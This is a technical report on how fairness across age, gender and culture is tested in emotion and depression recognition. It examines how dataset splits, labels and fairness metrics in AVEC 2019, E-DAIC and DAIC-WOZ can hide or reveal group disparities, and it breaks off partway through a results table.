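# Fairness of emotion and depression recognition across age, gender and culture, and what dataset splits hide or reveal

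## How emotion and depression recognition are tested for fairness

Affect recognition systems automatically infer a person's emotional state from their face, voice or words. Depression detection uses the same signals to estimate whether someone is depressed, or how severely. Both rely on machine learning, in which a model is trained on recordings already labeled with the person's emotional state or depression status, then predicts the labels for unlabeled recordings. The model may be more accurate for some groups than others, such as young adults compared with older adults, or men compared with women. Researchers test for fairness by looking for these differences and measuring them. Much of this depends on how they divide their recordings between training and testing.

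### Inputs, outputs and labels

Emotion and depression recognition models take a video, a sound recording, a transcript or some combination of them as input. Many use measurements taken from the raw signal rather than the signal itself. In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and colleagues (2026) reduced each interview to one list of numbers per speaker, including the variability of the pitch and the delay before an answer. An emotion model may output a category such as anger or joy, a set of facial muscle movements, or a position on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. A depression model outputs a yes or no, or a severity score.

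Each recording comes with a label, the answer a model is tested against. For emotions, the label is often the opinion of an outside rater who watches or listens to a clip and picks a word for it. *Female, white, 27?* (Pahl, Rieger and colleagues, 2022), a study of bias in facial-expression data, traces this practice to six emotion categories from the late 1960s, which their proponents believed everyone understood alike. Later research has undermined that belief, but the method is still used because picking a category is fast and needs no special training. Raters' backgrounds can also affect their labels. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, collects evidence that older listeners recognise anger and sadness in voices less accurately, and that raters do better with speakers from their own culture. A model that reproduces such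 labels perfectly also reproduces the raters' mistakes, and a test against the same labels counts those mistakes as correct.

Coders trained in the Facial Action Coding System mark which muscle groups move, without judging what the person feels. Coding one minute of video can take half an hour. Acted recordings can also avoid that judgment, because the instruction to the performer ("look frightened") can serve as the label. The label records what the performer was trying to show, but frightened people outside a studio may not look like that.

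Depression research relies heavily on self-report, usually through the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on eight symptoms: loss of interest, low mood, disturbed sleep, tiredness, poor appetite or overeating, a sense of failure, trouble concentrating, and slowness that other people could notice. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, for a total between 0 and 24 (Cheong, Bangar and colleagues, 2025, *U-Fair*). Researchers commonly treat 10 or more as depressed, so two people who score 9 and 10 get opposite labels. The label reflects what people were able and willing to say about themselves, not a clinician's diagnosis. Some datasets use the PHQ-9 instead, which adds a question about suicidal thoughts.

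Emotion recognition is in wider daily use than depression detection. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 UK call-centre workers in November 2025. Constant voice recording covered 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance, and it typically includes sentiment analysis, which scores how positive or negative a conversation is. Union representatives told them that these scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%, and many suspected that the software reacts to accents. In health care, Canary Speech (2026) added a voice-analysis tool for telehealth visits to Zoom's app marketplace in June. Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026), in *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, released a model trained on recordings from more than 23,000 people, which reached 71% for both sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches)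 and specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly rules out). Predicting teenagers' depressed moods from smartphone data, the subject of Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), is still at the research stage. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FG 2025 TrustFAA Workshop*, name driving, education and healthcare as areas for facial analysis. Offices may follow. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among companies interested in how people feel at work, though patent records don't show that the technology is in use.

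### Four things that "balanced" can mean

Researchers normally divide their labelled recordings into a training set, a development set and a test set. This division is called a split, or partition. They train the model on the training set. They use the development set, also called the validation set, to make choices that training does not settle, such as which version of the model to keep or at what estimated probability to call a person depressed. They use the test set only at the end, and publish the model's score on it. For small datasets, they often use cross-validation instead. They divide the recordings into, say, five parts, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the others.

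Authors who call such data balanced may mean any of four practices. These guard against different failures, and a dataset can be balanced in one of these ways but in none of the others.

A speaker-independent split (called subject-independent for faces) puts all recordings of one person into the same set. Without this rule, a model can learn that a particular voice has a depressed label and classify the same voice correctly in the test set without having learned anything about depression. Estevez and colleagues note that such speaker leakage may explain several published accuracies above 90%. But the rule doesn't control the demographic makeup of each set. In their own study, Estevez and colleagues randomly assigned each person to either the training or the test set, which leaves the number of older women in the test set to chance.

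A matched split gives every set about the same mix of groups and labels as the whole dataset. This guards against chance imbalances, such as a test set with hardly any men or a training set with too few severe cases. AVEC 2019, a research competition, matched its sets of depression interviews on age, gender and severity for this reason. In *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024) built five folds with equal ratios of depressed to non-depressed people and of women to men, so that any disparity they found would come from the model and not from the sampling. That is a sound reason to match, but matching also preserves any imbalance in the dataset, so if only one speaker in ten is older, about one in ten will be older in each set.

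Groups are equal-sized when each contributes the same number of people or samples. Training typically minimises an average error, to which a rare group contributes little, and equal numbers raise its contribution. In a test set, equal numbers also mean that each group's result rests on a similar amount of evidence. However, a dataset balanced on one attribute can be unbalanced on another. Pahl and colleagues pooled facial data on 526 people and more than a million video frames. Women appeared in 50.64% of the frames, but 70.97% of the frames showed people between 20 and 30, and 62.08% showed Euro-Americans. Age was the strongest bias they measured in two facial-analysis systems, with the best results for people under 34 and a sharp decline for older faces. A large number of frames can also come from very few people, and the peak at age 19 in their data came mainly from one long video of one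 young woman.

Group-by-label balance makes each label equally common in every group. If a dataset has 100 women, 40 of them depressed, and 100 men, 20 of them depressed, the groups are equal in size, but a woman is twice as likely to be labelled depressed. A model can then raise its score by treating a high voice as a sign of depression. With 30 depressed people in each group, this shortcut would not help. Splitting the data so that the training and test sets have the same proportions keeps the two-to-one imbalance in both, so the shortcut raises the test score too.

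### What the overall score conceals

Suppose a model is right for 80% of younger speakers and 50% of older ones. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, random guessing would also be right 50% of the time, so the model is useless for the older group.

| Test speakers | Younger, correct | Older, correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 younger, 10 older | 72 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 77% |
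| 50 younger, 50 older | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65% |

The model and the 30-point gap are the same across the rows, and only the groups' weights in the total change. A reader who sees 77% will think the system decent, and one who sees 65% will think it mediocre, but neither can tell from that single figure that the system does worse on older speakers. Equal group sizes make this failure count for more in the total, but readers can identify it only if a paper also reports the two middle columns.

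The mix of ages also matters earlier, in the development set, which researchers use to choose between versions of a model. For example, a rival model might be right for 76% of younger and 74% of older speakers. On a development set with 90% younger and 10% older speakers, it scores 75.8%, below the lopsided model's 77%. On an evenly split set, it scores 75% and the lopsided model 65%. Researchers who correctly matched the development set to an uneven dataset would therefore choose the model that is worse for older people.

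### Measures of fairness, and where they collide

Once results exist for each group, there are several ways to compare them. The plainest is the accuracy gap, here in the form that *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) gives for two genders:

accuracy gap = | accuracy for women − accuracy for men |

A gap of zero between groups is ideal. With more than two groups, researchers often use the largest gap between any pair. They may compare F1 instead of accuracy. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged people who are depressed. It is useful when depressed people are a minority, because a model that never flags anyone can then have high accuracy.

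Equal opportunity looks only at the true cases and requires the same detection rate in each group:

P(flagged | depressed, woman) = P(flagged | depressed, man)

The vertical bar means "among," so the left side is the share of depressed women the system flags. Equalized odds also requires equal false-alarm rates among people who are not depressed.

Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, leaves the true state out altogether and asks for equal rates of flagging:

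P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

Disparate impact turns the same comparison into a ratio, with 1 as the ideal:

disparate impact = P(flagged | woman) / P(flagged | man)

Fairness terms vary in meaning between studies. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) uses "equalized odds" for one minus the difference in detection rates, which is a form of equal opportunity. Cameron and colleagues define "equal accuracy" using mean absolute error, which is the error rate for yes-or-no predictions, so the result equals the accuracy gap. Cheong and colleagues use ratios throughout and count anything from 0.80 to 1.20 as fair. But a ratio of 0.80 becomes 1.25 when the two groups are swapped, so the same disparity passes in one direction and fails in the other. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of depression detection from video, avoids this by always dividing the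 smaller rate by the larger.

Whether a model counts as fair can depend on which measures are reported. On DAIC-WOZ, a set of American interviews, the method that Cheong and colleagues propose has a statistical parity ratio of 1.06 and an accuracy ratio of 0.95 for women relative to men, both well within the fairness band. But its equal opportunity ratio is 1.46, which means that it detected depressed women at nearly one and a half times the rate for depressed men.

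Some of these disagreements come from the arithmetic, so better engineering cannot remove them. In the earlier example of 100 women and 100 men, where 40 women and 20 men are depressed, a perfect detector flags exactly those people. Its accuracy is 100% in both groups, with no missed cases or false alarms. But it flags 40% of the women and 20% of the men, so disparate impact is 2 and the detector fails statistical parity badly.

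The detector has to start making errors to satisfy parity. It could flag 30 people in each group by missing 10 depressed women and flagging 10 healthy men. Accuracy is then 90% for both groups, so the accuracy gap is still zero, but the detection rate is 75% for women and 100% for men. Or it could flag all 40 depressed women and 40 men, 20 of them healthy. Parity and equal opportunity then both hold, but a quarter of the healthy men get a false alarm while no healthy woman does. Lin and colleagues explain that when true rates differ between groups, a detector whose output carries any information about the label cannot meet both statistical parity and equalized odds.

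A detector's accuracy can differ between groups solely because their rates of depression differ. For example, a detector might identify 90% of depressed people and wrongly flag 30% of the others among both women and men, which satisfies equalized odds. If 40% of the women are depressed, its accuracy for women is 78% (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70). If 20% of the men are depressed, its accuracy for men is 74%.

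Statistical parity can still be useful when the labels are suspect, because it does not depend on them. Equal opportunity treats the labels as the truth, so any bias in them carries over into the result. If depressed men tended to understate their symptoms on the questionnaire, a detector could have identical detection rates for men and women when measured against it and still miss many depressed men who were not labelled as depressed. However, using parity requires a reason to think that the underlying rates are equal, which is hard to justify for depression. Cameron and colleagues cite American research in which women aged 20 or over were nearly twice as likely as men to show signs of it. The perfect detector's ratio of 2 is therefore plausible.

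None of these measures suits predictions on a continuous scale, such as valence, arousal or a PHQ-8 total, without first cutting the scale into classes. There researchers often use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC, which runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only if every prediction equals its label:

CCC = 2·r·s_p·s_l / (s_p² + s_l² + (m_p − m_l)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between predictions and labels, s_p and s_l are their standard deviations, and m_p and m_l are their means. Predicting too high by the same amount every time lowers CCC but not r. For example, if the labels have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each prediction is exactly 0.2 too high, r is 1 but CCC is 0.67.

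CCC depends on how widely the labels vary, so comparing it between groups needs some care. Suppose a model's predictions are off by a constant 0.2 for two groups, whose labels have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. The CCC is 0.67 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, although the errors are the same. A gap in CCC may therefore mean that the model makes larger errors for one group, or only that raters gave that group a narrower range of scores. Reporting the average error alongside CCC helps to tell these apart.

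### Small groups

All of these figures are estimates from a limited number of people, and the groups of most interest tend to be small. If a test set contains seven depressed older men and the system detects five, the detection rate is 71%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For five out of seven, it runs from about 36% to 92%, so the system might miss most depressed older men or very few. With 50 detected out of 70, also 71%, the interval narrows to between 60% and 81%.

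Comparisons between two small groups are even less reliable. If a system is tested on seven depressed women and seven depressed men and misses two of the women, it detects 71% of the women and 100% of the men. But if the two misses fell at random among the fourteen people, a gap this large between the genders would appear 46% of the time.

This is also the best argument for equal-sized groups in a test set. In the age example above, 5 correct out of 10 older speakers gives an interval from 24% to 76%, while 25 out of 50 gives 37% to 63%. Testing more older speakers makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't shrink the gap itself.

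The shortage becomes severe when attributes are combined, which is necessary to learn how a system treats older women and not just older people or women. Estevez and colleagues' test set had 54 speakers, of whom 24 were women and 27 were 45 or older, but only 10 were women aged 45 or older. Each added attribute shrinks the group further, and a detection rate uses only the group's depressed members. About a third of the test speakers were depressed, and at that rate the 10 older women would include about three. Even if the system detected all three, the Wilson interval for its detection rate would extend down to 44%.

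Their results also show how small counts affect a published score. They report a normalised error, in which 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the more common class. For their best model, the error was 0.40 for men and 0.64 for women. In the youngest age band it was 0.33 for men and 0.67 for women, which looks twice as bad. But that band had seven men and six women, so those scores correspond to one misclassified man and two misclassified women. They rightly warn that poor statistics in groups this small can make a model look biased, though small groups can just as easily hide a real bias.

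Counting recordings instead of people does not solve this, because forty clips of one speaker resemble one another and carry much less information than clips from forty speakers would. Lin and colleagues recommend resampling whole speakers when calculating intervals. They also point to corrections for multiple comparisons. Twenty independent subgroup tests at the usual 5% level produce about one false alarm on average, even when the model has no gaps between groups.

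Many studies merge small groups. *Context Matters* compares white with non-white participants because the numbers for separate races were too skewed. Merging gives a steadier estimate, but that estimate is an average over people whom the system may treat quite differently. A high detection rate for one part of the merged group can hide a low rate for another, just as the 77% hid the result for older speakers.

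## Depression interviews split by age, gender and severity

In the 2019 Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC 2019), research teams estimated how depressed people were from recorded interviews. The organisers divided the interviews to give each set a similar mix of ages, genders and depression scores, so the competition is a good test of what a matched split achieves. Later papers that use these interviews contain enough counts to check the matching and some results by group.

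### The interviews and the rules

The interviews come from the Extended Distress Analysis Interview Corpus (E-DAIC), which contains about 73 hours of recordings of 275 American adults, each interviewed once. The researchers recruited veterans and members of the general public through online advertisements and flyers, not through clinics. Each person filled in the PHQ-8 and then talked to Ellie, an animated interviewer on a screen. In some sessions, a person in another room controlled Ellie (a "Wizard of Oz" setup), and in the others, software ran Ellie alone.

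*AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) used a training set of 163 people and development and test sets of 56 people each. Teams had to predict each person's PHQ-8 total from audio, an automatic transcript and facial measurements. They could not see the test labels, but each team could submit test predictions up to five times. The organisers ranked the results by CCC. A separate task on emotion across cultures used other recordings.

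### How closely the sets match

Ringeval and colleagues say that they preserved the mix of ages, genders and PHQ-8 scores, but for each set they list only the number of people and the hours of recording. Later papers give some of the missing counts. Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, count the people in each set labelled "depressed". Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, count those in the development and test sets who scored 10 or more. The training figure in the first row below follows from the total of 86 in *Leveraging Embedding Techniques in Multimodal Machine Learning for Mental Illness Assessment* (2025).

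| | Training (163) | Development (56) | Test (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 50 (31%) | 15 (27%) | 21 (38%) |
| "Depressed" label | 37 (23%) | 12 (21%) | 17 (30%) |

The rows should be identical, but they differ because 20 people who scored 10 or more are labelled "not depressed" in the dataset's files, four of them in the test set. If a model flags one of those four as depressed, its prediction matches the questionnaire score but counts as a false alarm.

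By either count, the test set has the largest share of depressed people. It has 21 people with scores of 10 or more, while exact matching would have given it 17 or 18. A random draw of 56 people would include at least that many about one time in six, so a random split could easily have matched severity as closely as this one did.

The splits match less well on gender. Tank, Pol and colleagues (2024), in *Depression Detection and Analysis using Large Language Models*, count 70 women and 93 men in the training set. Sadeghi and colleagues count 105 women and 169 men in the whole corpus, with one person's gender unknown. That leaves 35 women among the 112 people in the development and test sets, so women make up 43% of the training set but 31% of the other two combined. A random split would leave so few women outside the training set only about 3% of the time. Cheong and colleagues count 103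 women and 168 men in the corpus, but this small difference in published totals is not enough to close the gap.

One likely reason is that the organisers took the whole test set from interviews conducted by software. In E-DAIC's predecessor, DAIC-WOZ, a person controlled Ellie. If E-DAIC includes all 189 of those interviews, only 86 people were available for the 56 test places, which would have made it hard to match three attributes at once.

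Even a perfect match would have copied the corpus's surplus of men into every set. It would also have copied the difference in depression rates: 30% of the women and 21% of the men have a "depressed" label. (In the DAIC-WOZ training set the difference is larger, 39% against 22%, according to *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020).)

The development and test sets together have 12 women labeled "depressed". If these women are split in proportion to the number of depressed people in each set, about seven are in the test set, or perhaps nine if the questionnaire scores decide who is depressed. With seven, missing one more woman lowers the detection rate for depressed women by 14 percentage points.

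Ringeval and colleagues do not say whether they matched the attributes one at a time or in combination. A set matched one attribute at a time can be half women and half older people without including a single older woman. Three age bands, two genders and the questionnaire's five severity levels make 30 combinations, so a set of 56 has fewer than two people per combination on average. Some combinations are rare in the whole corpus. Only six people aged 18 to 25 have a "depressed" label, so a proportional test set would include one of them. Since the split is so far from matched on gender alone, it is unlikely to match closely on combinations.

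### A different interviewer in the test set

The training and development sets mix interviews controlled by a human operator with interviews conducted by software, while the test set has only the software-conducted ones. The organisers chose this split to find out how the absence of a human operator affects the predictions. The test set also matches realistic use, since an automatic screening tool would have no human operator.

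Ringeval and colleagues' baseline system, which averaged the predictions of voice and face models, reached a CCC of 0.336 on the development set and 0.111 on the test set. They concluded that depression seems harder to recognise when software runs the interview. That may be true, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the interviewer, because the test set also has more severe cases and the organisers had used the development set to choose which models to test, which tends to raise the development score.

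Tang and colleagues found that the transcripts contain some of the interviewer Ellie's words as well as the participant's, and that this can affect the results. When they separated the speakers, they removed a median of 12.7% of the turns in test interviews, compared with 7.4% in training and 6.6% in development. This raised their model's CCC on the test set by 0.027 to 0.089, depending on the model's inputs.

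This complicates any comparison between groups. For example, if older people talk less freely to Ellie when it is automated than when a human operates it, a model could do worse on older people in the test set because of the interviewer rather than their age. Training on both kinds of interview could not correct for that unless each kind included enough older people.

### Seven years of overall scores

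The 2019 baseline is no longer a useful comparison. Tang and colleagues showed that a formula using only the number of times a participant spoke reaches a CCC of 0.141 on the test set, higher than the baseline's 0.111. The winning team in 2019 reached 0.67, mainly by using the transcripts. Tank and colleagues got 0.781 by showing GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, two example interviews with their scores and asking it to score a third. The specialised model in *SIGMA*, published in November 2026, averages 0.762 over five training runs. Almost all of its accuracy comes from the transcript, which gives 0.746 on its own, while the voice or the face alone scores close to zero.

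Neither these figures nor the organisers' baselines are broken down by group, and Tang and colleagues state that they have not evaluated their model for demographic fairness. Their model misses 10 of the 21 test participants who scored 10 or more. If nine of those 21 were women and the model missed two women and eight men, it would detect 78% of the depressed women and 33% of the depressed men. If it instead missed seven women and three men, the published score would be the same, but the rates would be 22% and 75%.

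The same model's results also show that the "matched" sets are not interchangeable. Its AUC is 0.76 on the development set and 0.89 on the test set. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen depressed person gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen person who is not depressed.

The split gave the field a useful shared test, with men, women and a range of severities in the sets and no one's voice in both training and testing. Teams have been able to compare their methods on it for seven years. With almost no extra work, the organisers could also have published separate scores for women and men from the same predictions. They scored every submission themselves, and they must have had the participants' ages and genders, because they tried to match them across the sets.

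### Which group does worse

Researchers who wanted results by age and gender have sometimes abandoned the official split. Estevez and colleagues, citing "severe domain shifts between the official splits", pooled the interviews and drew a random test set of 54 people. However, a new split does not add cases of depression to the dataset. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) also redivides E-DAIC, after dropping people with incomplete data, and tests on 23 people, six of them depressed.

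Estevez and colleagues trained simple models, each on 15 voice features, and compared several ways of choosing those features. Two of these, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. A small neural network using the features chosen by LIME was right for 82% of the test speakers, the best result among 15 combinations of model and features. The next best reached 72%, and most were close to 67%, which is what a model would get by calling nobody depressed. The best of 15 results on a small test set is likely to be partly due to chance, so the 82% is probably somewhat high.

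The normalised error compares the number of mistakes a model makes on each group with the number it would make by always predicting that group's more common label. The reported figures are detailed enough to calculate the number of depressed people in each group and the average number of mistakes over ten training runs.

| Test speakers | People | Depressed | Mistakes, LIME features | Mistakes, SHAP features |
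|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Men under 30 | 7 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Women 30–45 | 8 | 4 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Men 30–45 | 6 | 3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Women over 45 | 10 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Men over 45 | 17 | 2 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

With the LIME features, the model is wrong about 27% of the women and 11% of the men. The paper describes a clear bias in favour of younger and middle-aged men and of older women. The result for older women comes from how the error is normalised. The model makes 1.1 mistakes on average in each older group, so its error rate is 11% for older women and 6% for older men. Only two of the 17 older men are depressed, so a model that calls none of them depressed makes two mistakes. Dividing 1.1 by that baseline gives the men a normalised error of 0.55. The baseline for older women is three mistakes, so their normalised error is 0.37.

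With the SHAP features, the two measures also conflict for women and men overall. The model is wrong about 39% of the women and 28% of the men, but its normalised error is 0.93 for women and 1.05 for men. It therefore performs worse for women on the first measure and worse for men on the second. Normalising is reasonable for testing whether a model improves on a simple guess, but it doesn't measure how often people in each group get a wrong result.

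The paper also gives a margin for each figure, and for some groups it is zero. These margins measure only how much the result changes when the same model is retrained on the same people, not how much it would change with six other young women. Other evidence also gives little reason to expect a gender gap in this corpus. Cameron and colleagues found no significant difference between the voices of depressed and non-depressed people in E-DAIC, and no significant sign that depression affects women's and men's voices differently, though a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

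### Equal detection and equal coverage

Two other groups of researchers tried to make the predictions fairer instead of only measuring them. Cheong and colleagues kept the official split and considered gender alone. Their method, U-Fair, predicts the eight PHQ-8 answers as separate tasks and learns how much weight to give each one. It minimises this quantity:

loss = average over genders of Σ ( error on question t / σ² + log σ )

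The model learns a separate σ for each question and each gender. A large σ marks a question as hard to predict for that gender and reduces its influence on training. The log σ term keeps the model from making every σ large. The values are separate for each gender because a symptom such as tiredness may be easier to predict from women's interviews than from men's, in which case a single weight would suit one gender better.

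Here are their E-DAIC results. The last four columns divide the women's rate by the men's, so 1 is ideal.

| Model | Accuracy | Detection rate | Flagging | Detection | Equalised odds | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question learned separately | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| All eight learned together, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| Weights shared by both genders | 0.87 | 0.26 | 3.86 | 2.31 | 8.21 | 0.92 |
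| U-Fair | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.94 |

The top row is their single-task model; the other three learn the eight questions together. U-Fair comes closer to equality than shared weights on all four ratios, and it detects depressed women and men at the same rate, but that rate is only 45%. The single-task model detects 87% of depressed people overall. Given its ratio of 0.57, it must detect nearly all of the men and a little over half of the women. U-Fair therefore equalises detection by finding fewer depressed people of both genders. It raises far fewer false alarms in return, but these fall mostly on women. Because the detection rates are equal, the equalised-odds figure of 5.00 can only come from a much higher false-alarm rate among women who are not depressed.

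The reported 90% accuracy does not fit the official test set. If 17 of the 56 test participants are depressed and the model misses 55% of them, it makes about nine mistakes even without false alarms, so its accuracy cannot exceed 83%. Cheong and colleagues say they did not significantly improve the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and they suggest repeating the work with cross-validation and with attributes other than gender.

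In *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, Li and Zhou (2025) equalise how often each group's true scores fall inside the ranges their model predicts. The model gives each person a range, such as 4 to 15, and the target is for 90% of true scores to fall inside the ranges. To reach that target, they set some people aside, check how often those people's true scores fall outside the model's first ranges, and widen the ranges accordingly. Using the same adjustment for everybody can leave one group covered more often than another, so they adjust the widening separately for each group until coverage is about equal.

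The proposed method was tested on DAIC-WOZ and three other datasets, but not on E-DAIC. On DAIC-WOZ, the ranges predicted by the simplest existing method contained 91.3% of women's scores and 95.6% of men's, compared with 92.2% and 92.7% for the proposed method. But the proposed method's ranges were 19.8 points wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 24. A range that wide, such as 2 to 22, is almost useless to a clinician, even if coverage is similar for women and men.

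Li and Zhou's only test by age used MODMA, a Chinese dataset of 52 people, where coverage was 90.8% for younger and 91.5% for older participants. The test set was a fifth of the dataset, or about ten people. The paper gives the participants' ages as 18 to 25 but divides them at 30, so it is unclear who was in the older group. Women had larger errors than men in some datasets and smaller ones in others, and Li and Zhou conclude only that differences exist, not that either gender is generally harder to predict.

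### The same methods in two clinical settings

*Context Matters* tested whether fairness carries over from one kind of conversation to another. It used videos of 148 low-income mothers, 73 of them depressed, each discussing a family disagreement with her child. It also used 135 clinical interviews with 50 patients in treatment for depression, each interviewed up to four times. The labels were based partly on clinicians' assessments, unlike E-DAIC's, which come from a questionnaire alone.

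The study compared two approaches. The classical one feeds measurements of facial muscles and head movement to a simple classifier, and the deep one uses features that a neural network learned from millions of face images. All of a person's recordings stayed in the same fold. Accuracy, averaged over depressed and non-depressed cases, was modest. The classical approach reached 62% with the mothers and 63% with the patients, while the deep approach reached 60% and 58%.

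The study measures fairness as the lower of two ratios between groups, one for detection rates and one for false alarms, so 1 is again ideal. The classical and deep approaches were about equally fair between white and non-white mothers, at 0.72 and 0.73. Between white and non-white patients, the classical approach scored 0.68 and the deep one 0.54. Features from facial muscles alone were the fairest in the patients' clinical interviews, at 0.87 for race and 0.98 for sex, but the least fair in the mothers' family conversations, at 0.65 for race.

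The groups are again small, with only seven non-white patients, who gave 16 interviews. At the overall rate, about six of those 16 would be interviews in which the patient was no longer depressed, and the false-alarm rate for non-white patients depends entirely on them. The study treats repeated interviews with one patient as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Its stated limitations include that most participants were white and that much larger samples would be needed to tell whether the results are stable.

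When the researchers trained a model in one setting and tested it in the other, accuracy fell to between 45% and 54%, about the level of guessing. The settings differ in the conversation, the definition of depression and the camera position, among other things, so the drop has no single explanation. Still, it means that a fairness result from one kind of interview is weak evidence about another. In E-DAIC's official split, the training data comes partly from one kind of interview and the test data comes only from the other.

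## Unequal depression rates among women and men in training data

DAIC-WOZ is the older part of E-DAIC, and most research on automatic depression detection relies on this one source of interviews, according to *Context Matters*. Its 189 interviews last 7 to 35 minutes, and a person controlled the virtual interviewer, Ellie, in all of them. They belong to a larger collection, presented in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (2014), that also includes interviews conducted by people and by autonomous software. *AVEC 2016* (Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues, 2016) used DAIC-WOZ for a competition in which teams classified each person as depressed or not. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) still uses the official split, but only as a controlled benchmark, because the data are too few and noisy to show that a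 system is ready for clinics.

### Depression rates in the three official sets

Valstar and colleagues list how many women and men are in each set of emotion recordings from the same competition, but they don't do this for the depression interviews. The counts below come from *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, except those for the test set, which come from *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*.

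| Set | Depressed women | Depressed men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training (107) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 1.74 |
| Development (35) | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 1.18 |
| Test (47) | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.96 |

The counterfactual study reports 7 of 25 men in the test set, but the number of men must be 23 to match both its percentage (30.4%) and the total of 47.

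The gap in depression rates between women and men differs widely across the training, development and test sets. Women are much more likely than men to be depressed in the training set, slightly more likely in the development set, and about equally likely in the test set. The training difference could be due to chance in who took part. Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, tested it and got a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Even if the difference arose by chance, it is still present in the 107 interviews the model learns from.

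Papers also report different numbers of depressed people in DAIC-WOZ. Valstar and colleagues' baseline detection rates fit 7 depressed people in the development set and 9 in the test set, not 12 and 14. The likely reason is that E-DAIC's files label some people with scores of 10 or more as "not depressed".

### How a voice's gender becomes a clue

Women's voices are higher than men's on average, so a recording contains a strong cue to the speaker's gender even without a gender label. In these 107 interviews, 39% of the women and 22% of the men are depressed, so a model can reduce its average training error by raising its estimate for high voices and lowering it for low ones. It can learn this adjustment long before it learns subtle signs of depression in speech. A woman and a man with the same signs of depression then get different estimates, and in borderline cases the model flags only the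 woman.

The most extreme form of the shortcut is a rule that flags every woman and no man. In the training set, this rule would detect 17 of the 31 depressed people (55%) and correctly clear 49 of the other 76 (64%). The average of those two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The rule would also get 60% on a test set with the same proportions, even though it uses only gender. On DAIC-WOZ's actual development and test sets, it gets 53% and 49%. The test set can expose the shortcut because it lacks the training set's link between gender and depression.

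Removing gender cues from the audio is hard because the voice measurements that best indicate depression also indicate gender. Yang and colleagues ranked 88 measurements by how well they separated depressed from non-depressed speakers in the training set. The top five, four of which describe pitch, were also among the 20 that best separated women from men.

The skew lets models take the shortcut, but it doesn't determine which gender a given model will favour. Cheong and colleagues also trained their four models on DAIC-WOZ. The model that learned each PHQ-8 question separately flagged women 0.47 times as often as men and detected depressed women at 0.45 times the rate for depressed men. The model that learned a weight for each question, shared by both genders, detected depressed women at 1.70 times the rate for depressed men. The test set has so few depressed people that a handful of different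 predictions can produce differences this large.

### Fourteen interviews of each kind

In 2020, Bailey and Plumbley pointed out that earlier researchers had not acknowledged the gender skew, and they tried to correct it. They divided the training interviews into four groups: depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men. The smallest group, depressed men, had 14 interviews, so they drew 14 at random from each of the others. Half the women and half the men in the remaining 56 interviews were depressed, so gender no longer predicted the label.

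They compared two kinds of neural network. DepAudioNet, which they rebuilt from another team's description, takes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Their own model takes the raw sound wave and passes it through one or two layers of filters. They suspected that the spectrogram made pitch, and therefore gender, easier to detect. They trained each network with two schedules, reducing the size of its learning steps after every two or every three passes through the data. The table shows F1 averaged over the depressed and non-depressed classes, before and after they cut the data to equal cells.

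| Model and schedule | Women | Men | Women minus men, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet, 2 | 0.628 → 0.547 | 0.539 → 0.497 | +0.089 | +0.050 |
| DepAudioNet, 3 | 0.665 → 0.573 | 0.527 → 0.514 | +0.138 | +0.059 |
| Raw sound, one filter layer, 2 | 0.546 → 0.608 | 0.618 → 0.606 | −0.072 | +0.002 |
| Raw sound, one filter layer, 3 | 0.526 → 0.613 | 0.659 → 0.660 | −0.133 | −0.047 |
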